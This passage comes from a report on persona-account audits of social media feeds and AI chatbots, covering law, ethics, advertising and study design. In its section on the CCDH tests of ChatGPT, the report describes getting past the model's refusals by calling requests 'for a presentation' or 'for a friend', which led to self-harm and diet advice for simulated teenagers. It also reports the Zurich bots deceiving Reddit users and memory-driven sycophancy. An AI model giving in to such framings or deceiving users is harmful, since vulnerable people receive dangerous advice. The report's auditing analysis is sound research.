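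Privacy is also a serious concern. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality-quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it, and passed the data to a political consultancy. A platform with that experience would understandably be wary of outsiders who promise to use data responsibly.

These reasons justify removing suspicious accounts by default, but they do little to justify suing over a published audit when the platform already knows who ran the accounts and can check what they did. Platforms can also have commercial motives. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that X was trying to stop a company from extracting public data while X sold its own tools for the same purpose.

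### What European law gives researchers

The Digital Services Act has no specific rule on false accounts, but Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. These are platforms that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

The broader right covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Both academics and researchers at nonprofits can use it, provided they study systemic risks in the EU, disclose their funding, protect the data and are independent of commercial interests. An auditor could use this data to learn more about the posts a persona received, but one user's feed isn't public in any ordinary sense.

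The other right covers internal data. A national regulator can require a platform to share it with researchers the regulator has vetted. The researchers must belong to a research organization, such as a university, so most newspapers and campaign groups don't qualify. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

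This second right could be very useful for studying harmful combinations. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list examples of data that researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of experiments on users. With such records, a researcher could count how many teenagers received a weight-loss ad beside a dieting video. Researchers could still use persona accounts to check whether the platform had handed over everything, as Bekavac and Mayer did for the public data.

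The Commission has begun to enforce the right to public data. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million for several violations, including terms that prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance by scraping.

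Auditors could cite the X decision to argue that a platform shouldn't be able to use its terms to block other legitimate research. However, a right to collect public posts doesn't obviously include permission to mislead the platform about who is collecting them. Solarova and colleagues' audit of TikTok's ads to minors depended on false birth dates, which Article 40 doesn't expressly permit.

Other European laws help in part. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize illegal access, but its preamble advises against criminal liability for a breach of terms of service alone. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy material for computer analysis if they have lawful access to it, and platforms can't remove that right by contract. It is unclear whether access through a false account counts as lawful. Auditors must also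 comply with data-protection law, because the feeds they record contain real people's names, faces and comments.

A 2024 directive gives defendants in cross-border cases some protection against abusive lawsuits over public participation, including early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims. It wouldn't stop a claim that a judge considered plausible.

The United Kingdom is further behind on giving researchers access to data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to share information with safety researchers, but researchers have no right to data under the Act until ministers make those regulations. The UK's hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has no specific defence for research in the public interest.

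### AI companies' terms and proposals for safe harbours

Auditors of AI assistants face similar restrictions. In their 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both required accurate registration details. OpenAI prohibited users from extracting its models' output automatically, and Anthropic prohibited automated access to its services except through its API or with its permission. This complicates research on personalization, because an API normally gives access to the model without the memory the consumer app builds up about its user. Telling an assistant an invented life story probably doesn't breach the registration requirement, since that concerns the account holder's details. Using a program to do this in 500 consumer accounts could breach the rules on automation.

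A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to create one for journalists and researchers who used temporary research accounts or collected public data automatically. To qualify, they would have had to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading people more than necessary. Facebook didn't adopt the proposal.

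Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They pointed out that some companies already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws in good faith, but these promises often didn't cover research into other harms. They asked for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Independent reviewers could help decide which researchers qualified, so that companies couldn't just favour researchers friendly to them.

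A persona audit needs both a promise not to sue and an exemption from account bans, because the platform could otherwise ban half the control accounts in the first week or sue the researcher after publication. The platform could reasonably ask for the researcher's identity, a limit on the number of accounts and a ban on messaging real users. It shouldn't ask to approve the findings, since that would let it suppress the audits that matter most.

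The table summarizes the law on the main steps of an audit. Publication is the most dangerous step for an auditor without much money, even though it is the one that free-speech law protects most directly.

| Act | Possible claim | US position | EU position | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account with false details | Hacking offence | Breaking the terms isn't enough, according to *Sandvig* | The 2013 directive advises against criminal liability for this alone | Fairly well, though the Supreme Court left part of the question open |
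| Opening an account with false details | Breach of contract | The platform can close the account, but may struggle to prove a loss | National contract law applies, and Article 40 gives no express permission | Poorly |
| Returning after a cease-and-desist letter | Hacking offence; breach of contract | Some courts may treat permission as withdrawn | Depends on national law | Poorly |
| Using someone else's login or identity document | Hacking offence; fraud | *Sandvig* offers no clear protection | Depends on national law | Poorly, and the risk is high |
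| Recording posts with software | Breach of a scraping ban; copyright or privacy claims | Two California judges have rejected X's contract claims, and one case is on appeal | Eligible researchers have a right to public data but must obey data-protection law | Partly |
| Having a language model run the account | Hacking offence; breach of contract | The Ninth Circuit treats a person as the one accessing the site | No specific rule in the Digital Services Act | Poorly |
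| Publishing the results | Disparagement, defamation or interference with business | Early dismissal is easier in California than in a Texas federal court | National law applies, with some protection against abusive cross-border suits | Poorly, and a defence can cost millions |

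## What auditors owe to other users, advertisers and their own staff

A legal audit can still harm people who never agreed to take part. When a persona account likes a self-harm video, the platform may become more likely to recommend it to other users. An advertiser may pay for an ad that only a program saw, and a researcher may have to watch the video to check how the software labelled it. These harms have probably been small in most audits so far, but their size depends on what the accounts do and how many do it.

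### Other users and creators

A like raises the count that the creator and other viewers see, and the platform can also use it to predict who else might want the post. These predictions are a particular problem for audits of harmful combinations. If a system recommends what similar users have liked, an account that likes both gym videos and self-harm videos is evidence that the two go together. Suppose only 200 real users in a country like both. An auditor with 40 such accounts would raise the total by a fifth, and the platform might then show self-harm videos to more boys who had only liked gym videos.

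Inflated counts can also mislead creators. Someone who posts starvation diets and gets a sudden burst of likes has a reason to post more.

Morosini and colleagues did not let their X accounts publish anything, and their university's ethics board granted the experiment an exemption. The accounts did like 14,095 posts, about 17 each, which is very few for a platform of X's size, but the likes may have clustered on the same posts. About 59 accounts shared each persona, and the team set the language model to answer as consistently as possible, so those accounts would usually have reacted alike to the same post. If X had shown all of them a post with ten likes, the post could have ended up with nearly 70. The team logged 13 follows, but the accounts followed more people than that because each had chosen some accounts from X's suggestions before the experiment began.

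The Kempelen Institute's audits of TikTok describe their precautions in more detail. Solarova and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues both had approval from the institute's ethics committee and attended four workshops with ethicists and lawyers. The workshops produced a list of 36 risks, which Pecher and colleagues rated by exposure, likelihood and severity. They list inflated view and like counts among the most important. In response, they ran as few bots as possible and collected only public metadata. Collecting only public metadata protects privacy but does not reduce the inflation of counts. They instructed 16 of their 68 accounts to like and bookmark videos that promoted the flat-earth theory or opposed vaccines.

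For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, the institute's researchers focused on popular videos, where a few extra likes hardly matter, and afterwards reversed every action they could. Removing a like corrects the count, but it doesn't undo a view or a recommendation TikTok has already made. Neither of the two later ethics statements mentions removing likes. An audit of harmful combinations may not be able to stick to popular videos, since some of the worst material is obscure.

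### The Zurich experiment

Personas can do much more damage when they talk to people. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly tested AI persuasion on its members. The bots wrote 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the bots' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers checked every comment by hand but asked neither the users nor the moderators for permission.

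The researchers also had a separate AI search people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, so the bots could argue more effectively. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent".

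The university's ethics review gave the forum's members very little protection. The ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. After the moderators complained, the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first opposed suppressing the results because it considered them important and the risks minimal, but the researchers later decided not to publish. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

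Other independent researchers condemned the experiment too. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote, "There is no question: this experiment was unethical."

Both the Zurich team and Morosini and colleagues used language models to act out invented people. The Zurich personas tried to change real people's beliefs, while the accounts in the Morosini audit reacted to existing posts on X. Morosini and colleagues say that letting their accounts post or reply would make the audit more realistic but require much more careful ethical review.

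### When deception is justified

The Zurich researchers argued that they could not have run the study if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Persona auditors have a stronger case for a similar argument. A platform that knew which accounts were tests could give them a cleaner feed, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Auditors also mainly deceive a company about how its own product is being used, and the public has a large interest in knowing what that product shows children.

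This argument covers only the deception the test needs. An auditor may have to give TikTok a false birth date, but doesn't have to tell another user a false life story. The Zurich team also had alternatives. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members.

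Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied hidden persuasion without infiltrating a forum. He assigned some of his 3,160 participants to a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The one-point shift doesn't show that the Zurich experiment was harmless. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the bots' comments were closer to the open conversation, except that they hid who was speaking. The experiment also gave the forum's members a reason to doubt that they were talking to people.

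Auditors shouldn't assume that users would excuse secrecy for a good cause. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users value transparency above every other feature of a social media experiment, including its purpose and impact. Auditors can't be open with the platform during the test, but afterwards they can publish what their accounts did and tell the platform which accounts they used.

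Approval from an ethics board doesn't guarantee that an audit is fair to everyone it affects, and the textbook *Bit By Bit* describes such a board as "a floor, not a ceiling". Ethics boards mainly protect the people a study observes or experiments on, so they may pay little attention to an advertiser or to a stranger whose feed changes slightly.

### What advertisers lose

The cost to advertisers is roughly

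accounts × sessions per account × ads per session × price per thousand views ÷ 1,000.

The table assumes a price of $10 per thousand views. The last row describes an invented monitoring program.

| Audit | Ads seen | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solarova and colleagues | 6 accounts × 10 sessions × about 9 formal ads = 543 | $5 |
| *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* | 42 accounts × 4 sessions × 62.5 ads = 10,500 | $105 |
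| Morosini and colleagues | 243,259 posts, assuming one ad for every ten = about 24,000 | $240 |
| Permanent monitoring | 10,000 accounts × 365 sessions × 50 ads = 182.5 million | $1.8 million |

The figure for the second audit assumes that all 42 accounts finished their sessions and that a quarter of the 250 videos in each session were ads. The figure for X is probably too high, because all the accounts were new and X says it keeps ads away from new accounts. Even if the true price were $30 per thousand, none of the three real audits would have cost advertisers more than about $730 in total. The permanent program would cost advertisers a lot of money, which would go to the platform.

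Even a small amount of wasted ad spending can matter to a small advertiser. Suppose a local eating-disorder clinic pays $50 for 5,000 ad views in its town, and an auditor runs 100 accounts there that each see the ad ten times. The audit wastes $10, a fifth of the clinic's budget, and some people who needed the clinic may not hear of it. Auditors should spread accounts across places and interests when the research question allows it.

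They should also keep accounts from clicking on ads, because many advertisers pay per click. If the accounts in the second row had clicked on 1% of their ads at $2 a click, they would have cost advertisers another $210, twice what the views cost. After the audit, the researchers can give the platform a list of their accounts so that it can refund the advertisers and remove the false activity from its statistics.

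### Realism and restraint

An account that only watches does the least harm to others, but it may never receive the feed the auditor wants to study. This happened in the pilot for the audit of TikTok's comment sections. TikTok may also be more likely to ban an account that only watches.

However, likes don't make an audit more realistic if the platform ignores them, as TikTok may have done with most of the likes in the Kempelen Institute's replication study.

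Auditors can run a small pilot to find out what a platform responds to. They could start by watching videos, then try rewatching them, and add likes only if the feed still doesn't change. In their prompt, Morosini and colleagues asked for an active response to at least one post in five. Opening the replies, which shows interest without publicly endorsing anything, counted as a response, and the accounts did that about ten times as often as they liked a post.

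Running fewer accounts also reduces an audit's effect on other people, but it can make the audit useless. Solarova and colleagues kept their number of bots low for ethical reasons, and six accounts were too few to show whether TikTok treated minors differently from adults. Swissinfo quotes Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, as saying of the Zurich study that "bad science is bad ethics". An underpowered audit still burdens other people while producing little knowledge.

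Limiting what each account does is often better than using fewer accounts. If 128 accounts each like 25 videos and then only watch, they leave 3,200 likes. Twenty accounts that each like 20 videos a day for ten days leave 4,000 likes, and auditors can answer fewer questions with them.

### Personas that meet real people

A persona that poses as a child may attract adults who want to contact children. It may also attract real children who think they have found a friend. The simulated minors in Solarova and colleagues' audit had a birth date and a viewing pattern but didn't need to speak to anyone, which is a good model for other audits. Auditors should make such accounts private where possible, turn off messages, and never use a photograph of a real child. Morosini and colleagues used computer-generated landscapes as profile pictures even for their adult personas.

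If an adult sends a child persona a sexual message, the researcher should preserve it and report it to the police without replying. Continuing the conversation to gather better evidence could alert the sender or interfere with an investigation. It would also turn the audit into an undercover operation against a person, which the ethics board hasn't approved and the researchers probably aren't trained to run.

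Auditors should get the moderators' permission before a sock-puppet account joins a support group. Members of a small group for people with eating disorders, for example, expect to be among others with the same problem, and a fake account breaks that expectation even if it never posts.

### Protecting staff

Following advice from ethics experts, Solarova and colleagues had only the study's own authors label videos by hand, as did Pecher and colleagues. This avoids passing disturbing material to outside workers who may have little support. But an author can be a junior researcher who finds it hard to refuse, so a project leader should let people opt out without giving a reason and make counselling available. Muting videos, blurring the images and limiting each person's hours on the task can also help.

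Software can do most of the labelling, but people still have to check it. They can estimate its overall error rate to within five percentage points from a random sample of about 400 posts, so nobody would have to watch all 6,781 posts from a test like *The Looks Trap*. Checking how well the software finds a rare kind of harm requires watching more posts, and the extra posts will often be the most upsetting.

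### Illegal material

Researchers need a plan for illegal material before the first account goes live, especially if they are studying sexualized content involving children. Possessing or sharing images of child sexual abuse is a serious crime in most countries, and a research purpose is often no defence. A researcher who encounters such an image should stop the session, note the time and the address of the post, and report the post to the platform and to the police or an authorized hotline. They shouldn't take a screenshot or show the image to a colleague.

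Automation makes illegal images harder to handle. A system that takes a screenshot every second, like the Kempelen Institute's, could copy an illegal image before anyone notices it. If the system then sends the screenshot to an outside company's language model for labelling, it has also shared the image. Researchers should agree in advance with a lawyer and, where possible, the police on how to isolate such files and who may delete them. A team that expects to find this material should work with an organization authorized and trained to handle it.

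### When to warn the platform

An auditor who finds an immediate danger to an identifiable person, such as a threat or a child in contact with an abuser, should report it at once, even if doing so exposes the test accounts and ends the audit.

For other serious dangers, the auditor should usually warn the platform before publishing. For example, an article that names a search leading to abuse material would help people find that material. Security researchers often handle a similar problem by telling the company privately and publishing after a deadline, commonly 90 days, whether or not it has acted. The Wall Street Journal gave Meta about three months before publishing its Instagram results. Where children are at risk, a few weeks is more reasonable.

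A brand's ad beside an extremist post is less urgent. The auditor can finish collecting data, save the evidence, and then give the platform and the advertiser a week or so to comment. Warning them earlier could lead the platform to remove the one example and leave the rest of the problem in place. The platform may correct factual errors, but it shouldn't be able to veto publication.

This limits one method for telling a real fix from a targeted patch, which requires an auditor to withhold some findings for a few weeks. It is acceptable to withhold a pairing that embarrasses a soft-drink company, but withholding one that sends weight-loss ads to teenagers with eating disorders would use those teenagers as a control group without their knowledge. TikTok's critics accuse it of having done this.

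## What persona accounts can tell us about assistants that know their users

Feeds recommend existing posts, but an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes a new reply each time and may base it on something the user said months earlier. It can therefore create a harmful combination that no moderator could have reviewed in advance. Morosini and colleagues list chatbots among the personalized systems that need outside audits, though their own experiment covered only X.

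### What an assistant can combine

An assistant's answer can combine a stored fact about the user, the user's current request, and an ad or product suggestion. The stored facts and past conversations make up the assistant's memory. ChatGPT builds its memory from earlier conversations even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

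Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that she is recovering from anorexia, and in June asks how to start intermittent fasting. A beginner's fasting schedule is acceptable advice for most healthy adults, but it could contribute to a relapse for her. A reviewer who read only the June conversation would see nothing unusual. An ad for a weight-loss app below the answer would add a third element to the combination of her history and the fasting advice.

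People often ask assistants about their health. Fortune (2026) reports that in an OpenAI survey, three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health questions.

### Ignoring a fact and misusing it

The assistant fails this woman if it ignores what she told it and gives her the standard schedule. It also fails her if it exploits what she said, by praising her self-control because she likes to hear it or recommending diet products because she worries about her weight. Switching memory off would prevent the exploitation, but would also leave the assistant unable to take what she said into account.

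Language models often give safer answers when they have the relevant facts about the user. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life, with and without the user's background. Adding the background raised the models' safety scores by 43.2%. The benchmark gave the models this background directly, whereas a real assistant has to store the right fact and retrieve it at the right moment.

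Personal information can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user increased its tendency to agree with the user by 45%. For the woman with anorexia, such a profile might both inform the model of her illness and make it less likely to contradict her.

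Models can also use what they know to a user's financial disadvantage. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes 325,000 experiments by Cisco Foundation AI and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 13 models received fictional user profiles with financial and job details. The flights that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to low-income ones. A more expensive flight may suit a rich traveller who wants a better seat, but the article warns that even someone who asks for the cheapest flight can be steered to a pricier one. An extra $198 does a wealthy person little harm, but a model that suggested an expensive loan because a user disclosed debt would do much more.

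### Fake teenagers on real chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had tested TikTok with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and in July 2025 it did the same with ChatGPT. Its report *Fake Friend* (2025) describes three invented American 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had a free account and a list of 20 prompts. The researchers spent up to two hours on each list and accepted some of the follow-ups ChatGPT offered. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they said the request was "for a presentation" or "for a friend".

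Bridget's account received advice about self-harm within two minutes, and Sophie's received a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes. In all, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. PBS reported that it also often shared helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express thoughts of self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust.

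The report's headline figure came from OpenAI's API rather than from these accounts. CCDH also sent each of its 60 prompts through the API 20 times, and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies, or 53%, to be harmful. All of the harmful replies came from 36 of the prompts, which produced one about 89% of the time (638 of 720). The 53% therefore depends heavily on which prompts CCDH chose. By the calculation used earlier for items in one account's feed, the 1,200 replies carry at most about as much information as 80 independent ones.

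The researchers got harmful answers to more prompts through the accounts than through the API, even though they tried each prompt 20 times in the API. CCDH suggests that the instructions OpenAI adds to ChatGPT may make it more compliant than the model alone. But in the accounts, the researchers also argued when ChatGPT refused and asked their questions in the middle of long conversations, which could explain the whole gap.

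*Fake Friend* is good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards for children were weak in mid-2025, because saying "for a friend" was enough to get past them. It is much weaker evidence about harmful combinations. Many of the prompts requested things dangerous for almost anyone, such as a diet of 500 calories a day. CCDH described no control accounts, such as an adult who asked Sophie's questions or a 13-year-old with no history of dieting talk, so its results don't show whether information about Sophie changed ChatGPT's answers. The accounts were also new, so ChatGPT had no memories from earlier months.

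Meta has used fake teen accounts on a much larger scale. In a project known internally as Cannes, which WIRED revealed in 2026, hundreds of contractors opened accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18 on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. They sent prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and copied the replies into spreadsheets, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. In one round in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that the project was still active on 21 April 2026 and that none of the three companies knew about it.

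Meta described paying contractors to pose as teenagers and test its rivals' chatbots as routine safety work, though it had dismissed the Wall Street Journal's test of Instagram as a "manufactured experience". The two positions are partly compatible, because finding out how a chatbot answers a child in crisis doesn't require the child to be typical. But the 45,000 figure measures the amount of testing, not how often the chatbots failed. Meta also couldn't have learned what difference the stated age made unless the contractors sent the same prompts from adult accounts.

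### What each kind of test misses

An auditor can use persona accounts to test a commercial chatbot, or have simulated users talk to the underlying model through the API. CITP warns that commercial chatbots differ substantially from the models behind them, because companies add their own instructions, tools and ways of personalizing answers.

| | Persona account on the product | Simulated user through the API |
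|---|---|---|
| Memory | The product's own | Whatever text the researcher pastes in |
| Ads | Included, if the account's plan has them | None |
| Repetition | Slow, and the company may close accounts | Thousands of replies in a day |
| Stability | The company may change the product during the test | The researcher can often choose a fixed version of the model |
| Main omissions | Years of history, and personal details that advertisers already hold | Storage and retrieval of memories, the company's instructions, age settings |

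Pasting "this user is recovering from anorexia" into an API request tests how the model handles the fact, but not whether the product would have retrieved it. Even if the model passes every such test, the product could still give that user a fasting schedule because the disclosure never reached the model. Testing only the product can reveal the bad answer without showing which component failed.

Both methods also depend on invented people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or any other source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. When a language model played the person, the figure was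 60.7%, so simulated users were a poor guide to how well real people would do.

The gap between simulated and real users matters for harmful combinations because the assistant can only respond to what the user discloses. A simulated user will probably state her diagnosis in a complete sentence, while a real one might only mention that food "got a bit out of hand" last year. An assistant that protects the first user might miss the second user's risk, so auditors should test vague disclosures as well as clear ones. Models may also detect that a conversation is a test and answer more carefully than usual.

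### Testing memory in real people's accounts

CITP used real people's accounts instead of inventing users. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their accounts. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being given the memory setting.

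ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so CITP used the difference between the two memory-off answers as a baseline for random variation. The difference between an answer with memory and one without it exceeded this baseline by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side. ChatGPT explicitly recommended whom to vote for in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. CITP calls these analyses preliminary.

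These effects are small, and a slight political slant is very different from dangerous medical advice. The shifts could still be much larger than average for a few of the 160 people, as they were for some of the 14 personas on X.

The design is very useful because CITP could ask ChatGPT the same question from the same account with memory on and off. On YouTube, researchers couldn't make the system ignore a viewing history, so they had to build bots that copied people's histories. Even with memory off, though, CITP notes that models can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so comparing the two settings may understate how much ChatGPT personalizes its answers.

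CITP also couldn't choose what the memories contained. A Democrat's account differs from a Republican's in many ways besides party, so the study can't show which stored facts changed the answers. Persona accounts can show this because the auditor decides what each one discloses.

Persona accounts are also safer for testing dangerous advice. CITP's participants read every answer before sharing it. If people with eating disorders did the same in an audit of fasting advice, they would see the replies the researchers were worried about, and the test questions might stay in their assistants' memories.

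### Crossing memory with a vulnerable fact

The best test of a harmful combination would vary both the memory setting and what the user has disclosed. Half the persona accounts would mention an eating disorder during an ordinary conversation, and the other half would discuss something neutral for the same length of time. Days later, in a new conversation, every account would ask the same everyday questions about food and exercise, with memory either on or off. Raters would judge whether each reply was unsafe for the user who asked. The table gives invented results for 200 replies in each cell.

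| Unsafe replies | User disclosed an eating disorder | User disclosed nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory on** | 50 (25%) | 10 (5%) |
| **Memory off** | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) |

The effect of the combination is

(25 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 10 percentage points.

With memory off, the assistant can't tell the two users apart, but the vulnerable user still scores 10 points higher because the raters judge each reply for a particular person. The same fasting schedule is safe for one user and dangerous for the other. With memory on, the gap grows to 20 points, and the assistant's answers become more dangerous even though it has information that could have made them safer.

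The same calculation can separate the two kinds of failure. In the next table, only the top left cell of the previous one changes.

| Unsafe replies to the vulnerable user, memory on | Effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +10 points | The assistant uses the fact badly |
| 15% | 0 | The assistant ignores the fact |
| 2% | −13 points | The assistant uses the fact to protect the user |

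An effect of zero wouldn't mean the assistant was safe, because it would still give the vulnerable user unsafe replies 15% of the time. The effect could also be zero because memory improved some replies and made others worse, and the changes cancelled out. Auditors should therefore publish all four rates and read the replies.

With 200 independent replies per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point effect runs from about 1 to 19 points. If those replies came from only 20 accounts per cell, ten from each, with an intra-account correlation of 0.05, the interval would widen to about −1 to 21 and include zero. A better design would take one reply with memory on and one with memory off from each of 400 accounts, in random order, although AI companies' terms on automated use could make this difficult. The auditor should also use many questions, since CCDH's results suggest that the answers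 depend far more on the question than on chance.

Three additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- After the last question, the auditor checks whether the assistant had stored the disclosure. Checking earlier by asking the assistant would remind it. If it hadn't, the seeding failed, and the account says little about how the assistant uses such facts.
- Another group of accounts makes the disclosure in the same conversation as the question. If the assistant is careful with these accounts but not with the ones that rely on memory, the fault lies in storing or retrieving the fact.
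- The raters judge every reply twice, once as if the user had an eating disorder and once as if she didn't, without knowing which account received it. This shows whether memory changed the text of the replies or whether the same text was simply going to a more vulnerable person.

### Which assistants show ads

ChatGPT began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The more expensive plans had no ads at launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

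Other companies were taking different approaches when *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared them in May. Google was showing ads around and sometimes within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads. The paper found no official documentation of paid ads in the Gemini app, Grok, Mistral's Le Chat or DeepSeek. According to Fortune, Google had said in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app.

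Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target ads on its social media platforms, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. Meta says it excludes conversations about health, political views and sexual orientation, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). An auditor would need to talk to Meta's assistant and then look for the ads in another app, such as Instagram.

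When ads launched in ChatGPT, they weren't supposed to appear in conversations on sensitive topics, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. Southern's (2026) *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that by August, OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules on sensitive subjects four times since March. An audit from the spring may therefore describe rules that no longer apply.

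A rule based on a conversation's topic also doesn't protect the person in later conversations. It could keep ads away from the woman's disclosure in March and still allow a weight-loss ad in June, when she asks for packed-lunch ideas and nothing in the conversation is sensitive.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's ad system could connect the two conversations. In February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads (quoted in Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). At the end of August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads depended on the current topic and not on past chats or memories. OpenAI may have changed the system, or the two descriptions may apply to different countries or settings.

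If ads draw on her past chats, an advertiser might reach her because of her illness, but if they don't, the system can't use those chats to keep weight-loss ads away from her. OpenAI could let the ad system use sensitive disclosures only to block ads. It would still be handling very private information for advertising, and some users would reasonably object even if this protected them.

Advertisers also influence who sees an ad. They can target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026). A diet company could presumably use this to reach its former customers. A persona account with a new email address and phone number won't be on any company's list, so an audit that uses one would miss this kind of targeting.

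Advertisers can also write "context hints", short descriptions that help the system match an ad to suitable conversations. *CHO-Bench* (2026) used language models to write such hints and tested them on the researchers' own ranking systems. The hints moved the target ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places and raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of hint. Hints that described a type of customer did slightly better than hints about the product's features. The experiment didn't use ChatGPT's own system or look at vulnerable users, but it suggests that an advertiser could produce a harmful pairing by describing its customers as people who are unhappy with their weight. In that case, the assistant's memory might have played no part in the pairing.

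### Has anyone audited the pairings?

Several groups have studied ChatGPT's ads, but none of their reported results covers whether an ad was dangerous for the user who received it.

The largest study is a sock-puppet audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, which Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* summarizes. In research they published in August 2026, 91 accounts representing different income and racial groups used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied an account's odds of receiving an ad by 0.98. A difference of $50,000 would therefore multiply the odds by

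0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47, since 0.98 is a rounded number.

For the effect of income, the effective sample size is closer to 91 accounts than to 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online also lists differences in what the accounts talked about as a possible explanation, so the result may reflect responses to a user's behaviour as well as to her income. Morosini and colleagues avoid this by keeping the behaviour the same. The audit found no significant effect of race, but the researchers cautioned that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about it.

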